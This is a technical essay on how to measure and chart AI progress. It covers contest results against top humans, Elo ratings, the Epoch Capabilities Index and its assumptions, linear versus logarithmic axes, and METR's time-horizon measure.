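The bar exam result is now mainly of historical interest. AI systems have since moved from exams for ordinary candidates to contests for the best people in a field. In several of these contests, no human scores higher than the best AI system, so percentiles can't describe further progress.

At the International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI scored 35 out of 42 in 2025. A model from the Chinese company RedNote achieved the first perfect AI score in July 2026 (Chen, 2026, *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*). No later model can score higher, so the contest can't show whether one is better.

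At the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, OpenAI's system rose from the 49th percentile in 2024 to the 98th in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026). If contestants' abilities are roughly normally distributed, that is a gain of 2.1 standard deviations. Another gain of the same size could add at most 2 percentile points.

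*Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2026 a system from the chipmaker NVIDIA scored 535.4 out of 600 on the IOI problems. The best human scored 498.27. The run was unofficial and the organisers did not supervise it, but the team completed it before the problems became public and kept to the contestants' limits on time, internet access and submissions. Any score from 499 to 600 would have ranked the system first.

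Raw scores are also hard to compare across years, because each year's contest has new problems. About a twelfth of the contestants get gold medals, and the score needed for one rose from about 360 in 2024 to 438.3 in 2025, then fell to 361.12 in 2026. A model that scored 400 every year would have won gold in 2024 and 2026 but not in 2025. Giving the gold threshold and the best human score alongside the model's score shows how hard that year's contest was.

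OpenAI's system came second in 2025 and first in 2026 in the open-ended optimisation division of the AtCoder World Tour Finals, a contest in Japan for elite programmers. That one-place rise is a poor measure of how much the system improved. The 2025 winner, Przemysław Dębiak, guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the 2026 system, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). In the division for exact algorithms, the system scored 8,300 points and the best human scored 4,300. It solved all five problems, including two that none of the 12 human finalists solved.

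### Competition ratings

Elo ratings, originally designed for chess, avoid some of these problems because they have no fixed maximum. If two players have ratings r₁ and r₂, the first should beat the second with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ - r₁)/400))

This is the S-curve from section 1 in different units. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by 10, and a lead of about 174 points adds one unit of log-odds. The programming site Codeforces uses a version of this system for contests with many participants. It also rates problems, and *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) explains that a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose rating equals their own.

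OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) gives both ratings and percentiles for a series of systems on simulated Codeforces contests:

| System | Rating | Percentile | Rating gain | Percentile gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11 | | |
| o1-preview | 1,258 | 62 | 450 | 51 |
| o1 | 1,673 | 89 | 415 | 27 |
| o1-ioi | 2,214 | 98 | 541 | 9 |
| o3 (early version) | 2,724 | 99.8 | 510 | 1.8 |

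The rating gains are all between 415 and 541 points, while the percentile gains shrink from 51 points to 1.8. Converting the percentiles to z-scores doesn't fully remove this distortion. The gains in z are 1.5, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, which still looks like a slowdown because strong Codeforces contestants are spread out much more widely than they would be in a normal distribution. Ratings or raw scores, when available, are better than values reconstructed from percentiles.

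The comparison group matters as much here as it did for the bar exam. o1-ioi ranked in the 98th percentile on Codeforces but the 49th at the 2024 IOI, where the other contestants were some of the world's best young programmers. The rules matter too. When OpenAI raised the limit from 50 submissions per problem to 10,000, the system's IOI score rose from 213 to 362, just enough for a gold medal.

Later systems are so near the top of the percentile scale that it can barely show further gains. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports a rating of 3,206 for the largest model in its series, which would rank 23rd among human contestants. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announcement gives a rating of 3,455, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) gives 3,471. The ten highest human ratings on an undated page, *Codeforces rating distribution*, range from 3,376 to 3,792, and 3,471 would rank sixth among them. The best model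 rating rose by 747 points from o3 to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, more than at any step in the table, but the percentile could rise by at most 0.2.

These ratings are estimates from simulated contests, and companies calculate them in different ways. The usual method works backwards from the model's rank. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *When Elo Lies*, give the formula. If the human participants have ratings r₁ to rₙ and the model's rank is m, its rating is the value of r that solves

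m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r - rᵢ)/400))

The right-hand side is the number of people who should beat a player rated r. *Solvita* (2026) uses a similar method and sets m to 1 when the model beats every human. The margin of victory then has no effect, so the rating again has a ceiling. In a contest with 1,000 people, first place gives a rating of 3,200 if they are all rated 2,000, and 2,400 if they are all rated 1,200.

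This may explain part of a result from Zheng and colleagues, who tested five models on contests from Codeforces's four divisions. Kimi K2 averaged 2,388.5 in Division 1, the hardest, and MiniMax-M2 averaged 2,054. In Division 4, where opponents are weaker, both averaged 1,500.5. The choice of division changed one model's rating by 1,122 points. Submitting a model's failed attempts before its successful one, instead of after, lowered its rating by up to 394 points, and repeating the same contests changed a model's average by up to 349. Every rating gain in OpenAI's table is smaller than the largest of these effects, so ratings from different evaluations can't reliably show whether the pace of progress has changed.

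Even one developer's rating for a model can change between papers. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the smaller V4-Flash model a rating of 3,052, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* gives it 3,289. This 237-point difference is larger than the 182-point improvement from V4-Flash to V4.1-Flash in the later paper. An update to V4-Flash or a different set of contests could explain the difference.

*LiveCodeBench Pro* rates models by the difficulty of the problems they solve, so the ratings don't depend on rank. This method still needs problems that the best models fail, because if a model solved every problem, its rating would be finite only because the method assumes a bell curve for each model's rating.

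### Charts that set human performance to zero

Another common type of chart puts many benchmarks on one axis by rescaling each to its human score. *Plotting Progress in AI* (2023), a blog post by Kiela, Thrush and colleagues at the company Contextual AI, updated a widely shared example. For each benchmark, it sets the best result in the original paper to -1 and human performance to 0. A result X becomes

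(X - H) / |S - H|

where S is the starting score and H the human score. If a benchmark starts at 70% and people score 90%, a model with 80% is at -0.5.

Dividing by the initial gap makes every line start at the same height, even if one benchmark began far below human performance and another just below it. Suppose people score 88.1% on the test from the steady example, which matches an ability of +2. The slope of the line then depends on when researchers introduce the test:

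| Test introduced | Starting score | Years to reach human score | Average slope per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 1.8% | 3 | 0.33 |
| Year 1 | 11.9% | 2 | 0.50 |
| Year 2 | 50.0% | 1 | 1.00 |

The last line is three times as steep as the first, although the models improve at the same pace throughout. The time to reach the human score is the initial gap in ability divided by the pace of progress. The lines therefore get steeper when models start closer to human performance on newer benchmarks, and flatter when researchers respond with much harder tests, even if the pace of progress stays the same.

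Researchers changed both their tests and how they used them during the period Contextual AI's charts cover. Models saturated the language benchmark GLUE within a year of its introduction, and its replacement, SuperGLUE, even faster. Researchers then wrote much harder benchmarks. They also began to test models with few or no examples of the task, instead of training them on it first. The lines for the newer benchmarks are slightly less steep, but still much steeper than those for benchmarks introduced before the recent boom. Some of that difference is probably real acceleration, but the charts alone can't show how much.

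A small initial gap also magnifies errors in the human score. Suppose a benchmark starts at 85%, people score 90%, and a new model reaches 90%. If a better study finds that people score 92%, the model's score falls from 0 to -0.29. On a benchmark that started at 20%, the same correction would lower it only to -0.03. The choice of people can matter even more. On GPQA, the science test from section 2, "human level" could mean the experts' score or the much lower score of skilled non-experts.

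Scores can't rise far above zero, the human level, when people already score close to 100%. If people score 98% and AI scores started at 50%, a perfect model reaches only +0.04. A chart of such benchmarks shows AI rising quickly to human level and then leveling off, even if its ability keeps improving.

We can fix most of this by converting the scores to log-odds and subtracting the human value without dividing by the initial gap:

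logit X - logit H

In the steady example, every line then rises by 2 units a year, regardless of when the test came out. The lines start at different heights, which correctly shows that some tests began closer to human performance. Tests with a wide mix of difficulties will still have flatter lines, for the reasons in section 3.

### Reporting a comparison with people

To add human performance to a progress curve:

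1. Give the raw score, the maximum and the conditions, including the number of attempts and any tools. For a contest with new problems each year, add the medal threshold and the best human score.
2. Name the comparison group and keep it the same for every model. "First-time candidates in July" is specific enough to check, while "humans" is not.
3. If only percentiles are available, convert them to z and show the range that rounding allows. Treat the result as approximate, especially above the 98th percentile.
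4. Plot ability on a scale that continues above the best human, such as log-odds on hard problems or a rating based on problem difficulty. Draw the median candidate and the best human as horizontal lines.

Human scores can't show how far apart two models are if both beat every human. Comparing them requires problems that at least one of the models fails, or direct contests between them. At AtCoder in 2026, the two problems that no finalist solved provided some evidence of ability above the best human's, but if a later model also solved all five problems, comparing the two models would require a harder contest.

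## Put scores from many tests on one scale

The corrections so far work on one test at a time, but no single test covers a wide enough range of ability for a long progress curve. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. Older models all score near zero on a test hard enough for today's best models. A curve from GPT-2 to the present therefore has to combine tests of very different difficulty.

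Test designers can widen the range of a single test, but the test then measures each level less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* considers a benchmark with 1,000 questions. If all the questions are about equally hard, the test detects small differences between models near that level and almost nothing elsewhere. If their difficulty varies widely, the test covers a wide range but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

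### How overlapping tests can be joined

Models that have taken two tests show how the tests' scores correspond. Suppose models A and B took both an old test and a new one, while model C took only the new one.

| Model | Old test | Log-odds | New test | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73.1% | +1 | 11.9% | -2 |
| B | 88.1% | +2 | 50.0% | 0 |
| C | not taken | ? | 88.1% | +2 |

From A to B, the log-odds rise by 1 on the old test and by 2 on the new one, so the new test is twice as steep. The two sets of log-odds fit the line

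new = 2 × old - 4

C's +2 on the new test therefore corresponds to +3 on the old one, or an expected score of 95.3%. C is as far above B as B is above A. On the old test alone, the gain from B to C would have looked about half as big as the gain from A to B (7 points compared with 15).

When tests can differ in both difficulty and slope, joining two of them requires at least two shared models. Any error in those models' scores carries over to every model that took only the new test. If B had scored 60% on the new test instead of 50%, C's position would fall from 3 to about 2.7. More shared models average out some of this error. Two tests with no models in common can still be joined through a third test that shares models with both.

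### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) joins 41 benchmarks in this way, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Its equation is

score = σ(slope × (ability - difficulty))

where σ is the S-curve from section 1. Each point of ability adds the benchmark's slope to the log-odds of the score. The Rasch model from section 3 is the special case in which all slopes are equal. The index also treats a whole benchmark as if it were one question, because developers often publish only total scores.

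The fit simultaneously estimates one ability for each model and a difficulty and slope for each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the fit uses only the scores. It doesn't use release dates, developers or training compute, so it can't be biased towards a smooth trend over time. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because scores outside that range are little help in placing it on the scale.

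As in the Rasch model, the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The unit is arbitrary too, because doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves all the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI settles both by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. If C is a model's ability on the scale used during fitting, then

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C - C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 - C_Sonnet)

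*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, instead gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 had an ability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The formula converts GPT-4's value to 125.0 and o3's to 146.7, close to the 126.2 and 147.1 that Epoch AI published in September 2026 using more data. GPT-5's value is 66% higher than GPT-4's on the paper's scale but 19% higher on the ECI. Neither percentage is meaningful, because each depends on where its scale puts zero.

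### Noise, clipping and uncertainty

Real scores scatter around the curve. Epoch AI assumes that they follow a beta distribution with a standard deviation of

2s √(p(1 - p))

where p is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise at a score of 50%. This distribution can't produce a score of exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch AI first clips all scores to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

In section 3, the choice of clipping value could create or remove an acceleration. The choice matters less here because the fit allows for noise. If s is 0.1, a perfect score clipped to 99.9% fits best with an expected score of 98.8%. Clipping it to 99.99% instead would raise the expected score to 99.3%. The difference is about 0.5 in log-odds, compared with 2.3 when we convert the clipped scores directly.

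Dividing the noise by the steepness of the curve gives the uncertainty in ability from a single test:

SE(ability) ≈ 2s / (slope × √(p(1 - p)))

Several tests with independent errors narrow this down, so four equally informative ones halve it.

Epoch AI moved the index to a Bayesian model in November 2026, which gives a range of plausible values for each ability instead of a single best value. The published ECI is the average of that range, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because their values are fixed by definition. Every other model's interval describes its position relative to those two.

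The intervals can be wide compared with the gaps between leading models. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, which still came from the earlier method, Claude Fable 5 led with 162.5 (interval 159.3 to 165.8), followed by GPT-5.5 Pro with 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). The index therefore gave little reason to think that one was more capable than the other. GPT-4's interval was even wider, from 120.8 to 130.1.

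### Why the same progress looks gradual on one test and sudden on another

Epoch AI illustrates the effect of the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, while the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21.

| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
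| 150 | 59% | 72% |

To go from 20% to 80% on a test, a model has to gain

2 ln 4 / slope = 2.77 / slope

points of ability. That is about 35 points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, the climb takes two and a half years on WeirdML and eleven months on ARC-AGI.

The next table shows a series of models that improve by exactly 14 points a year and reach the difficulty of both tests in year 2.

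| Year | ECI | WeirdML | Gain | ARC-AGI | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117.4 | 9.6% | | 0.3% | |
| 1 | 131.4 | 24.6% | 15 points | 5.0% | 5 points |
| 2 | 145.4 | 50.0% | 25 points | 50.0% | 45 points |
| 3 | 159.4 | 75.4% | 25 points | 95.0% | 45 points |
| 4 | 173.4 | 90.4% | 15 points | 99.7% | 5 points |

On ARC-AGI, the yearly gain grows ninefold between years 1 and 2, then collapses in year 4. On WeirdML, it never doubles. Someone who followed only ARC-AGI would report a breakthrough and then a stall, while WeirdML alone would suggest fairly steady progress.

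The steep test is more precise near its midpoint but soon becomes useless further away. If both tests had the same noise, s = 0.1, a single score would locate a model with the following standard errors, in ECI points:

| Distance from the test's difficulty | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| 10 points | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| 20 points | 6.7 | 7.9 |
| 30 points | 9.1 | 22.3 |

A sudden rise on a steep test is therefore good evidence that models have reached the test's level of difficulty, but poor evidence that they are improving faster than before. To compare gains on two tests, we should divide each gain in log-odds by that test's slope. For example, a gain of 2.1 in log-odds corresponds to 10 ECI points on ARC-AGI and 26 on WeirdML.

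### How well the curve fits

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. A complete table would have had 6,802 scores, so about four-fifths were missing. The fit had 253 free parameters: 179 abilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, minus two because the scale's zero and unit were fixed. The fitted values minimised the squared errors plus a small penalty on extreme values.

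The curve explained 86% of the variation in scores. Its typical error was about 10 percentage points, which is small on a scale from 0% to 100% but large compared with the gap between two leading models. The difficulty estimates were least certain for the newest and hardest benchmarks, on which few models had scored well. The researchers thought the fit probably overestimated their difficulty.

An appendix to the paper tests a different link function, the assumed curve that converts the gap between ability and difficulty into a score. It replaces the S-curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation, against 86.4% for the S-curve, but the S-curve did slightly better on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit. These differences are too small to show which curve is better.

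For claims about pace, however, the two curves can give very different answers. On the straight line, going from 80% to 90% takes the same gain in ability as going from 50% to 60%. On the S-curve it takes twice as much. The effect is easy to see in the last two years of the steady example, when the score rises from 50.0% to 88.1% and then to 98.2%:

| Assumed curve | Gain in year 3 | Gain in year 4 | Change of pace |
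|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve (logistic) | 2.00 | 2.00 | none |
| Cumulative normal curve | 1.18 | 0.92 | 22% slower |
| Lopsided S-curve, p = e^(-e^(-x)) | 1.70 | 1.95 | 15% faster |
| Straight line | 0.38 | 0.10 | 73% slower |

Each row has its own unit, so numbers can only be compared within a row. The same three scores can show steady progress, a slowdown or an acceleration, depending on the unit.

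Joining tests reduces this problem, because a model near the ceiling of one test is often in the middle of another. In the middle, the symmetric curves in the table are all nearly straight and agree fairly well. The lopsided curve still gives a different result. In the example with models A, B and C, it makes the step from B to C about 1.5 times as big as the step from A to B.

### The case against equal intervals

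*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), the essay from section 1 that doubts whether any good scale of AI capability exists, takes this argument further by comparing the ECI to an IQ score. IQ tests rank people and then assign the ranks to a bell curve, so the step from 85 to 100 is as big as the step from 130 to 145 only by convention. The ECI's link function also sets the size of steps by convention. It makes the step from 27% to 88% three times as big as the step from 27% to 50%, but nothing in the scores requires that ratio.

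Lewis considers the choice between common link functions a relatively minor problem. The ECI correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the same models, so the broad picture changes little even if we ignore the size of the gaps between scores. The more serious problem is the assumption that benchmarks' curves differ only in difficulty and slope.

If we assume that every benchmark's curve has the same logistic shape, only one ability scale fits the scores, though we can still choose its zero and unit. With the single test in section 1, we could replace ability x with e^x and still predict every score, as long as we changed the curve to match. With many tests, the same replacement would give each benchmark a curve of a different shape, which the assumption rules out.

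Real benchmarks may not meet that condition. In Section 4's example, steady progress on five-step tasks looked like a slowdown from 9.5 units a year to 2.2 when scores were converted straight to log-odds. An index that fits a logistic curve to such a test can show the same false slowdown. The risk is greatest where the index links an old test to a new one, because the models that took both often score near the top of the old test and near the bottom of the new one, where the shape of the curve matters most.

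Statisticians can drop the assumption of a common shape and require only that scores rise with ability. Lewis points out that this approach, called Mokken scaling, leaves us with little more than the order of the models. With older data included, the *Rosetta Stone* paper gives an early version of GPT-3 an ability of 1.01, GPT-4 1.62 and GPT-5 2.61, so the second gain looks about 1.6 times as big as the first. If we take the natural logarithm of each ability, the order stays the same but the gains become nearly equal, at 0.47 and 0.48.

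Lewis's third objection is that researchers usually design new tests to separate current models and those expected soon, so the tests change along with the models. If progress slowed but each new test covered a narrower range of ability than the last, scores on each test could still climb as quickly as before. Steeper fitted slopes for the newer tests can reveal this, but only if the curves have the assumed shape. Lewis suspects that a change in the tests could explain part of the apparent acceleration of 2024, which section 9 examines.

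Schools have struggled with a similar problem when joining exams from different grades into one scale to follow pupils over several years, which testers call vertical scaling. Lewis notes that some methods stretch the upper end of the scale and others compress it, so the same pupils' progress can seem to speed up or slow down as they get older. Little evidence shows which method is right. School testers also have far better data, with hundreds of questions and thousands of pupils, while Lewis counts about 50 benchmarks and 200 models in the ECI.

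If all benchmarks had the same slope and shape, equal steps on the scale would multiply the odds of success equally on every test. Even then, Lewis argues, the scale would measure success on benchmark questions, which need not be proportional to skill at the work those questions represent.

### The case for reading the index as linear

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear in its *FAQ*, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not rise in proportion. For instance, when the index came out, a 5-point rise roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete.

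In the model, equal steps on the scale multiply the odds of success on a given test by the same factor, wherever they start. A gain of 10 points multiplies the odds by e^2.1, or about 8, on ARC-AGI and by e^0.8, or about 2.2, on WeirdML. If these factors really stay constant across the range, the scale is useful for predicting scores, however it relates to capability more broadly.

Because the fit doesn't use dates, the nearly straight trend among the best models since September 2024 is also some evidence that the index's intervals are equal. But it can't prove this, for the reason given in section 1.

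A better test is whether different sets of benchmarks give the same answer, as Regnault checked whether thermometers of the same type agreed. *Rosetta Stone* refitted its model 100 times, leaving out randomly chosen benchmarks each time. With all the benchmarks included, the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. In the refits, the median was 0.54, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. Changing the benchmark that set the zero and unit also made little difference.

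So the average pace is fairly robust to random changes in the mix of benchmarks, staying within about 20%. The test can't reveal an error that all the benchmarks share, such as a wrong curve. It also doesn't cover deliberate changes in the mix, such as adding ten new coding tests at once. Epoch AI's claim of linearity is a reasonable working assumption, but a change of pace that appears only on the ECI needs support from other evidence.

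### One ability or several

A single index also assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Benchmark scores do tend to rise together. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as maths or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

These correlations arise partly from comparing old models with new ones. Suppose maths and coding are unrelated skills, but developers improve both by 2 units a year, while individual models vary around each trend with a standard deviation of 1. The two skills will have a correlation of 0.84 among models released evenly over four years, but only 0.08 among those released within the same six months. Epoch AI similarly warns about benchmarks with a wide range of release dates, because models from 2019 and 2025 will rank the same way on almost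 any test.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for further dimensions with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of scores that capture the most variance. The first component captured about half the variance and gave similar positive weights to many benchmarks. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at working with computers and tools but weaker at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

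The post offers two explanations for the dominant first component. One deep ability may improve performance on everything, or developers may be improving many separate abilities at the same time because customers want them all. The Claude pattern is weak evidence for the second explanation, since Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at maths. If developers stopped working on one skill, it would keep improving under the first explanation, but under the second it would fall behind and the index would no longer describe it.

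*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study that used answers to individual questions. It compared six structures using more than 4,000 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models. The first number below measures misfit, so lower is better. The second number, calculated on answers left out of the fit, is the chance that the fitted structure gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one.

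| Assumed structure | Misfit | Prediction of unseen answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general ability | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| General ability that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Correlated abilities, one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| General ability plus unrelated benchmark abilities | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| General ability plus correlated benchmark abilities | 0.04 | 0.77 |

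The most flexible structure fit the data most closely but predicted unseen answers poorly, a sign that it was fitting noise. The structure with a general ability plus a separate ability for each benchmark did best overall. A structure with a single ability also did well, but it left out something real about the individual tests. None of the structures explained all the links between questions. Many entries on the leaderboard are modified versions of the same few models, so the 4,000 models provide less independent evidence than 4,000 unrelated models would.

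Differences among a model's abilities can affect a progress curve in ways that an overall fit hides. On SWE-bench Verified, the *Rosetta Stone* model underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score and overestimated Gemini 2.0 Flash's. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If new coding benchmarks enter an index just as a strong coding model comes out, that model's index score will rise partly because the index now gives more weight to coding.

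Epoch AI also publishes versions of the index for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. For maths and software, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general index and re-estimates the models' abilities using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a maths score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better at maths than its other results would suggest. But *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using these versions to compare long-run progress between fields. The method scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so they can show a single jump in maths but not whether maths has improved faster than coding over several years.

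### What survives a different curve or a different mix

The conclusions that need only the order of the models are the safest, but even they can depend on the choice of benchmarks.

| Conclusion | With another link function | With another mix of benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| One model is far more capable than another | Holds | Usually holds |
| One of two closely matched models is ahead | Can change | Can change |
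| One developer is a certain number of months behind | Roughly holds | Can change |
| One leap was bigger than another | Can change | Can change |
| Progress was steady, or sped up | Can change | Can change |
| One model is 20% more capable than another | Has no meaning | Has no meaning |

Changing the link function can't reorder two models on a single test, but it can in a joint fit of several tests because it changes how much weight each test gets. Such reordering mainly affects models that are close together or have taken different tests.

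Rescaling doesn't affect a lag measured in months, as section 1 showed. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, had an ECI of 157.3 in the September data, about 5 points below the best model. The first model to pass 157.3 was GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March, so Kimi K3 was a little over four months behind. But the 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7. The best models passed those two levels in December 2025 and April 2026, so the lag could be from about three to seven months, even before allowing for errors in the other models' scores.

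*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also suggests another option, which is to track specific milestones instead of one overall number. A milestone such as "solves half the tasks on this test" keeps its meaning when the index changes. Epoch AI refits the whole ECI whenever new results arrive, so the value of a point can change, and old models' scores can move even if nobody has tested them again.

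The best way to check a claim about pace is to refit the index with different assumptions. Epoch AI's code is public, so we can replace the S-curve with a straight line, leave out the newest benchmarks, or use only benchmarks that existed before the supposed change. If the change shrinks sharply in one of these versions, it depends on the assumption we altered. If it stays about the same size in all of them, the choice of curve or benchmarks is less likely to have caused it.

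## Choose between a linear and a logarithmic axis

The choice of axis can make the same growth look steady or explosive. On a linear axis, equal distances stand for equal differences, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 90 to 100. A logarithmic axis shows equal ratios as equal distances, so the step from 10 to 20 is as tall as the step from 50 to 100.

Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year. We draw two linear charts of it, one ending in year 5 and the other in year 10, each scaled so that the latest point touches the top.

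| Years before the end | Value, chart ending in year 5 | Value, chart ending in year 10 | Height on either chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32 | 1,024 | 100% |
| 1 | 16 | 512 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 256 | 25% |
| 3 | 4 | 128 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 2 | 64 | 6% |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 3% |

Wherever the chart ends, about half of the rise happens in the last year, so growth always seems to have just taken off. On the first chart, it seems to take off in years 4 and 5. On the second, the values for those years are in the bottom 3% of the chart, and growth seems to take off around year 8.

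On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth is a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Faster growth bends the line upward, but the bend can be easy to miss. Suppose the first doubling takes 7 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. After 35 months, the series has doubled 6.6 times, compared with 5 times if every doubling took 7 months. On a logarithmic chart, it has risen only about a third further. But its doubling times add up to 7 / (1 - 0.9) = 70 months, so the formula gives infinity at month 70.

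Forecasts can depend heavily on such a bend. In January 2026, METR noted that the AI Futures timelines model, which forecasts when AI will automate coding, has a parameter for how quickly successive doublings get easier. Changing it could move the forecast from 2028 to 2050.

### Success and error near the limits

For a score between 0% and 100%, we can take the logarithm of either the success rate or the error rate. The steady example gives opposite answers on the two axes:

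| Year | Score | Doublings of success over the year | Halvings of error over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | | |
| 1 | 11.9% | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 50.0% | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 88.1% | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.2 | 2.7 |

Progress seems to slow to a stop if you plot the success rate on a logarithmic axis, and to keep accelerating if you plot the error rate on one. The log-odds (the logarithm of the success rate minus the logarithm of the error rate) rise by the same amount every year.

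A log success axis is useful when success is rare. If an AI system rarely succeeds at a cyberattack, going from 0.1% to 0.2% doubles the number of successful attacks, and log success shows this clearly. Near 100%, log success is almost flat, while log error shows how quickly failures are disappearing. Going from 99% to 99.9% removes nine failures in ten, which matters for work that AI can take over only if it is very reliable. However, faulty questions can keep the measured error rate from falling below a certain level, so log error can level off while the model is still improving.

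### METR's time horizon

Unlike a test score, METR's time horizon can grow without limit, and its growth looks very different on linear and logarithmic axes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure, defined as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. It describes the difficulty of the tasks, and a model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to do them.

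METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. Skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity attempt the tasks. METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times, and uses expert estimates or times from test runs where it has no reliable measurements.
2. A model attempts each task six times, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
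3. METR fits an S-curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time.
4. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

If t is the human time, h the horizon and β the slope, the curve is

logit p = β (log₂ h - log₂ t)

This is an item response model in which log t is the difficulty and log h is the ability. Each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by β. With a horizon of 2 hours and a slope of 0.7, a model succeeds on 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is

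h × 2^(-1.39/β)

or about 30 minutes.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that failures on very easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. For recent models, other reasonable curves would reduce the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%. If we change Claude Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes, its estimated 50% horizon falls by about a quarter, even though it now passes more tasks.

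A 50% success rate at a given task length can also be an average over tasks the model always completes and tasks it always fails. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes on METR's original set of tasks. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### A steady line and an explosive curve from the same data

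On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the best models have improved along a nearly straight line since 2024, while their time horizons have shot upward. These two pictures are largely compatible. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* compared its original ability scale with METR's horizons and found

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69C - 4.58)

where C is the model's ability. The researchers fitted the line to the logarithm of the horizon for about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest, with an R² of 0.85. The next table compares the formula's results with METR's estimates, as Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives them.

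| Model | Ability C | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3 hours |

METR's horizons helped to determine the formula, so the close match is not an independent test. But the table shows how the choice of axis can reverse a comparison between two steps. The step from GPT-4 to o1 is almost twice as big as the step from o1 to GPT-5 when measured in ability (0.68 compared with 0.37), but only about a third as big when the formula is used to convert ability to minutes.

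On this scale, a gain of ln 2 / 3.69, or 0.19 units, doubles the horizon. At the pace of 0.55 units a year from section 6, the horizon doubles about every four months. Steady growth in C and exponential growth in the horizon are the same trend in different units.

The same pattern appears in METR's data without the index. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to a rise of about 6 percentage points in the share of METR's tasks that a model solves. This is because the tasks take humans from about 1 second to 30 hours, a range of almost 17 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale, each doubling would bring another 100/17, or about 6%, of them within reach. A model that solves 70% of the tasks would therefore have a horizon about 32 times as long as one that solves 40%.

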